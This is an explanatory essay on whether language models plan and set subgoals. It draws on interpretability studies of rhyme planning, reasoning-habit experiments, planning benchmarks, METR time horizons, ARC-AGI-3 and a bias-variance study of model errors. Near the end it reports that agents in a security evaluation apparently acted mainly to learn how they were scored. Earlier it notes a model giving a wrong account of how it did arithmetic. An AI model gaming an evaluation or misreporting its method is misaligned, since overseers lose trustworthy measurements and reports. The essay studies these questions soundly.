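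An electric kettle does poorly on such a test. Its behavior can usually be predicted by assuming that it is trying to boil the water and then stop. But if someone leaves the lid open, the steam escapes without reaching the metal strip that switches the kettle off, and many kettles keep boiling. Predicting this requires a description of how the steam and the strip work, rather than of what the kettle is trying to do.

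Animals can also fail this test. *Reward is enough* gives the example of a squirrel that hides nuts to avoid hunger. In the 1960s the zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels on liquid food in cages with nothing to dig in. When he gave them nuts, they scratched at the hard floor, put a nut down, pushed it with their snouts and made the movements of covering it with soil, though the nut remained in plain view.

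## Planning and subgoals in language models

A language model that writes "First I'll fill the kettle" may not be following a subgoal. People often write such sentences when they describe making tea, so a model trained on their text will tend to produce them too. To test for a goal, researchers can change the task and see whether the model still reaches the right result. They can also find something inside the model that seems to represent a goal, change it, and see what happens to the output.

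A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, a program shows the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token better. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or repairing software, and the training makes text that led to reward more likely. Most leading models now also write out some reasoning before they answer.

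Developers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model outputs a command, an ordinary program called a harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

Programmers did not give language models a goal stack, a table of differences or a list of operators. People do still supply goals, since trainers decide what earns reward and users say what they want. It is less clear whether a model forms its own subgoals while working on a request.

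### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a program that produces one token at a time can plan. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". The model could have composed most of that line freely and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, which is roughly what the researchers had expected, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work.

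They found a plan instead. To see inside the model, they trained a second network to imitate parts of it using 30 million "features", units that often respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed the activity in the original model:

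- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and it also changed the words leading up to the ending.
- When they suppressed both words and activated "green", the model tended to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.
- When they made the same change at other positions in the text, it had no effect.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word they had planted 70 per cent of the time.

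An engineer can change the tea robot's goal in the same way, so by that standard the planned word is an explicit goal, though a tiny one. But it isn't part of a goal stack, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, more like the competing units in Loosemore's design.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their tools give a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The study therefore shows that the model can plan in this way, but not how often it does.

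In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in 23 openly available models with a simpler method. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of first lines that shared one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference between the averages to the model's activity while it was writing. One model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

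Steering changed the middle of that line as well as its end. To test whether the middle words prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, then asked the model to finish each line without seeing the first one. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even with no line to rhyme with, so the earlier words already made that word more likely. Steering also worked on questions with one-word answers, where it could change both the answer and the article "a" or "an" before it.

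The smallest of these models has only a billion parameters. Models that small can look a few words ahead but are poor at long tasks, so this ability can't be enough to make a system general. It is also very different from dividing several hours of work into stages.

### Subgoals in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a subgoal such as "first find the total" stays in the text, where it can guide everything that follows and a person can read or edit it. But a model's account of its own method may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

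Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied whether habits of written reasoning help a model learn. They trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. The player has to reach a target by combining given numbers, for example making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

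Both models started out poor at the game. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

Gandhi and colleagues counted how often four habits appeared in the models' writing: checking results, abandoning a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the training. To test whether this caused the difference, they trained new copies of Llama on various examples before giving them the same reinforcement learning.

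| What Llama practised first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30 per cent |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholders of the same length | About 30–35 per cent |
| Examples with all four habits | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Examples with all four habits but wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the four habits | Comparable to Qwen |

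This is good evidence that the habits helped, since longer text alone did not. It is much weaker evidence for subgoals in particular, because practising only backtracking (abandoning failed approaches) also brought a substantial improvement. When Llama had practised all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but made subgoals and working backwards less common.

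Countdown may be too short for subgoals to matter. With four numbers, there are 36 ways to combine two of them, then 18 ways to combine two of the remaining three, and then 6 ways to combine the last two, for at most 3,888 sequences. A player who checks her results can get far by trying likely ones. Subgoals save the most work when there are too many sequences for this approach. Gandhi and colleagues also expect the useful habits to depend on the task.

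### From simple blocks to planning competitions

Planning can be tested without deciding what a model's words mean, because a program can check whether the model's plan works. PlanBench, a widely used test, includes block problems like Sussman's, with at most five blocks, that can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Early language models did badly on it, and did worse when researchers replaced words like "stack" with meaningless ones. Several groups concluded that language models couldn't plan.

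*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward in five domains and concluded that language models need to be combined with classical planners to get consistent results.

That conclusion soon needed revising. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since extended to models from 2026. Some problems have hundreds of blocks and need more than a thousand steps. Each model received the same formal description as the classical planners and had to output a complete plan without using any other software. A separate program checked the plan. The researchers also made a second version of the problems in which they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical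 planner.

| Solver | Problems solved, ordinary names | Problems solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least for problems of this kind. But the systems' results differed greatly in some domains. In one where a man picks up spanners and tightens nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In a domain about planetary rovers, the planner solved 31 and Gemini solved 16. Corrêa and colleagues say the language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats.

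The language models also needed large clusters of specialised chips, whereas the planners ran on one processor with a 30-minute limit and solved some problems in seconds.

Gemini's written reasoning gives some idea of how it works. In the blocks domain, it often puts every block on the table and then builds the towers from the bottom up. This familiar method avoids the Sussman anomaly. Gemini may have learned it from the training text, just as a person may have learned it from a teacher. When the names were replaced with random ones, Gemini still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. Memory can't fully explain these results, because Gemini solved nearly as many problems in the other four domains as it had with the original names.

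The models can therefore find long sequences of actions that meet a stated goal. But Corrêa and colleagues supplied the goal, the objects and the operators, as Ernst and Newell had done for GPS.

### Tasks that take hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses tasks that are closer to ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, though the model may finish them much sooner.

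Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times people on each task, runs each model about eight times on it, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* the model's horizon, such a curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. It then completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, half of the two-hour ones and only 20 per cent of those that take eight hours.

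In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. METR's regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

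A model's horizon can grow because it sets better subgoals or because it makes fewer mistakes. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one failure ruins the task, the chance of success falls to about half after 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent, this takes 138 steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, even if the model plans exactly as it did before.

METR attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes suggests goals of some kind, because an agent that notices a failed test and repairs its program must have something to compare the result with. In software, however, the error message often provides that comparison.

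The tasks also limit what we can infer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that all the original tasks were in software engineering or research. METR also looked at other areas, such as self-driving cars and ordinary computer use, but much of that data was less robust. A 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that a robot could look after a guest for 16 hours.

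### Games that don't explain their goal

In all these tests, someone tells the model what to achieve. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of general intelligence, released a benchmark that does not state the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games played on a grid of coloured cells. The games contain no words or instructions and are designed not to resemble existing games. A player has to work out by experimenting how each game works and what counts as winning, and then win. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two of them finished on first sight.

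The score rewards players for needing few actions. If a strong human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a limit slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 per cent. Beyond roughly that point, the official test stops the attempt. Later levels count for more than early ones.

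At release, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. A model that finished every level as slowly as the rules allow would have scored about 4 per cent, so the best model must have failed most levels. Six months later, the results were very different.

| Date | Model | Games | What the model kept between actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Its visible replies | 0.50% |
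| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Its visible notes | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its visible notes | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its private reasoning too | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Its visible notes | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Its private reasoning too | 99.9% |

The semi-private games are harder than the public ones, and outsiders can't study them in advance. The fairest comparison between models therefore uses the semi-private scores, which rose from 0.50 to 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including one of TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent when the two models ran in different harnesses.

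The difference between the harnesses is relevant to planning. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With their harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score nearly tripled, and it produced a sixth as much text.

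This resembles an experiment that removes an agent's plan and then restores it. But the discarded reasoning also contained what Sol had learned about the game's rules, so we can't tell which loss hurt its performance. A cleaner experiment would delete only the statements about what to do next. OpenAI was also testing its own model, though the Foundation's results for Astra show a similar gap between harnesses.

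According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's visible notes include objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured mechanisms on the screen. These look very much like subgoals, and they can influence what the model does because it rereads them on later turns. The best performance is the hardest to examine because much of the reasoning in the higher-scoring harness is hidden from outsiders.

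Astra scored 96.7 per cent in that harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7 per cent in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The amount of reasoning at each turn seems to have mattered less than how much Astra could carry over from earlier turns.

The paper on ARC-AGI-3 lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and says that a player must choose its targets partly from its own "intrinsic drive". The games test whether a model can discover what winning means, but they don't test this drive, because the official instructions include the goal: "Your goal is to win." Discovering what winning means is still an important advance on GPS, whose programmers had to define success, and it partly answers Loosemore's objection to abstract goals. "Win" is as vague as "improve thyself" until it is interpreted, and Astra can now interpret it in games that nobody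 has explained to it.

Each game has one correct interpretation, though, and confirms it by moving the player to the next level. By contrast, a guest who doesn't feel welcome may thank the robot anyway. ARC Prize says the games have predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI.

### A wrong goal or a muddle

If language models pursue goals, their failures might show it. A system with the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, while one with no stable goal should fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running each model at least 30 times on most tasks and splitting its error into two parts:

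error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose a robot should put two spoons of sugar in a guest's tea.

| What the robot does | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always puts in four | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts in none or four, equally often | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Puts in two or four, equally often | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

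The first two robots are equally bad on average, but only the first behaves as if its goal were to make the tea sweeter. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence".

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen models on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This pattern arose partly because hard problems take longer, but it also held between long and short attempts at the same problem. The long attempts were about as accurate overall, but their errors were less consistent.

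Making the models larger didn't reliably fix this. In the Qwen family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions seemed to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

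Averaging several answers reduces variance, since the random errors partly cancel out. An agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't repeat an action such as sending an e-mail and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. That would weaken forecasts such as Omohundro's, which depend on a system pursuing some end consistently. But they tested models from 2025, on tasks with clear right answers that fitted what the models had learned to do. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

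The measure also can't show whether a single run had a goal. Suppose a robot makes perfect tea on half its runs and perfect coffee on the other half, though the guest always wants tea. Its results vary widely, yet it pursues a definite goal competently on every run. A language model might likewise interpret its task differently each time and then follow that interpretation through. To detect this, researchers would have to examine the steps within each run as well as compare the final results.

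Agents can behave as though they have adopted a subgoal that nobody gave them. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation seemed to act mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### Did generality come before subgoals?

A critic of goal systems can argue that language models became general before developers added goals. GPT-3.5 could discuss thousands of subjects, translate and write simple programs, yet it solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 planning problems. Its breadth came from predicting text. On this view, reinforcement learning and harnesses only directed knowledge that the model already had.

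A defender can answer that GPT-3.5 was general only in conversation. It could explain how to organise a wedding but could not have been trusted to organise one. Models became able to carry out long tasks when they began to reason at length, write down plans and check their progress, and Sol did much worse when its harness discarded its plans. If a general AI has to do things as well as talk about them, by this argument the models became general only when they began to set subgoals.

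The timing fits the defender's account, but developers changed many things at once. Between GPT-3.5 and Astra they collected more data, used far more computing power, extended reinforcement learning and improved the harnesses. A model that made fewer mistakes per step would complete longer tasks even without better subgoals. In the Countdown study, the only experiment here that varied subgoal setting separately, the models improved without it.

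Researchers could test the defender's claim more directly by repeating the rhyme experiment on a long task. They would look for an internal representation of a subgoal, such as "make this test pass", change it halfway through, and see whether the agent's next hour of work changed to match. If it did, the subgoal would be guiding the work as an entry in the tea robot's memory does. If the agent kept working towards the original result, its written plans might describe its work more than they guide it.

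The critic's account also has a weakness, because the text that gave these models their broad abilities is full of people's goals. Recipes, repair manuals, proofs and novels all describe people who want something and take steps to get it. A model that learns to predict what a host will do after she fills the kettle has to learn something about why she filled it. Gandhi and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviors that a model already shows, and Llama acquired useful ones from mathematical text that contained them.
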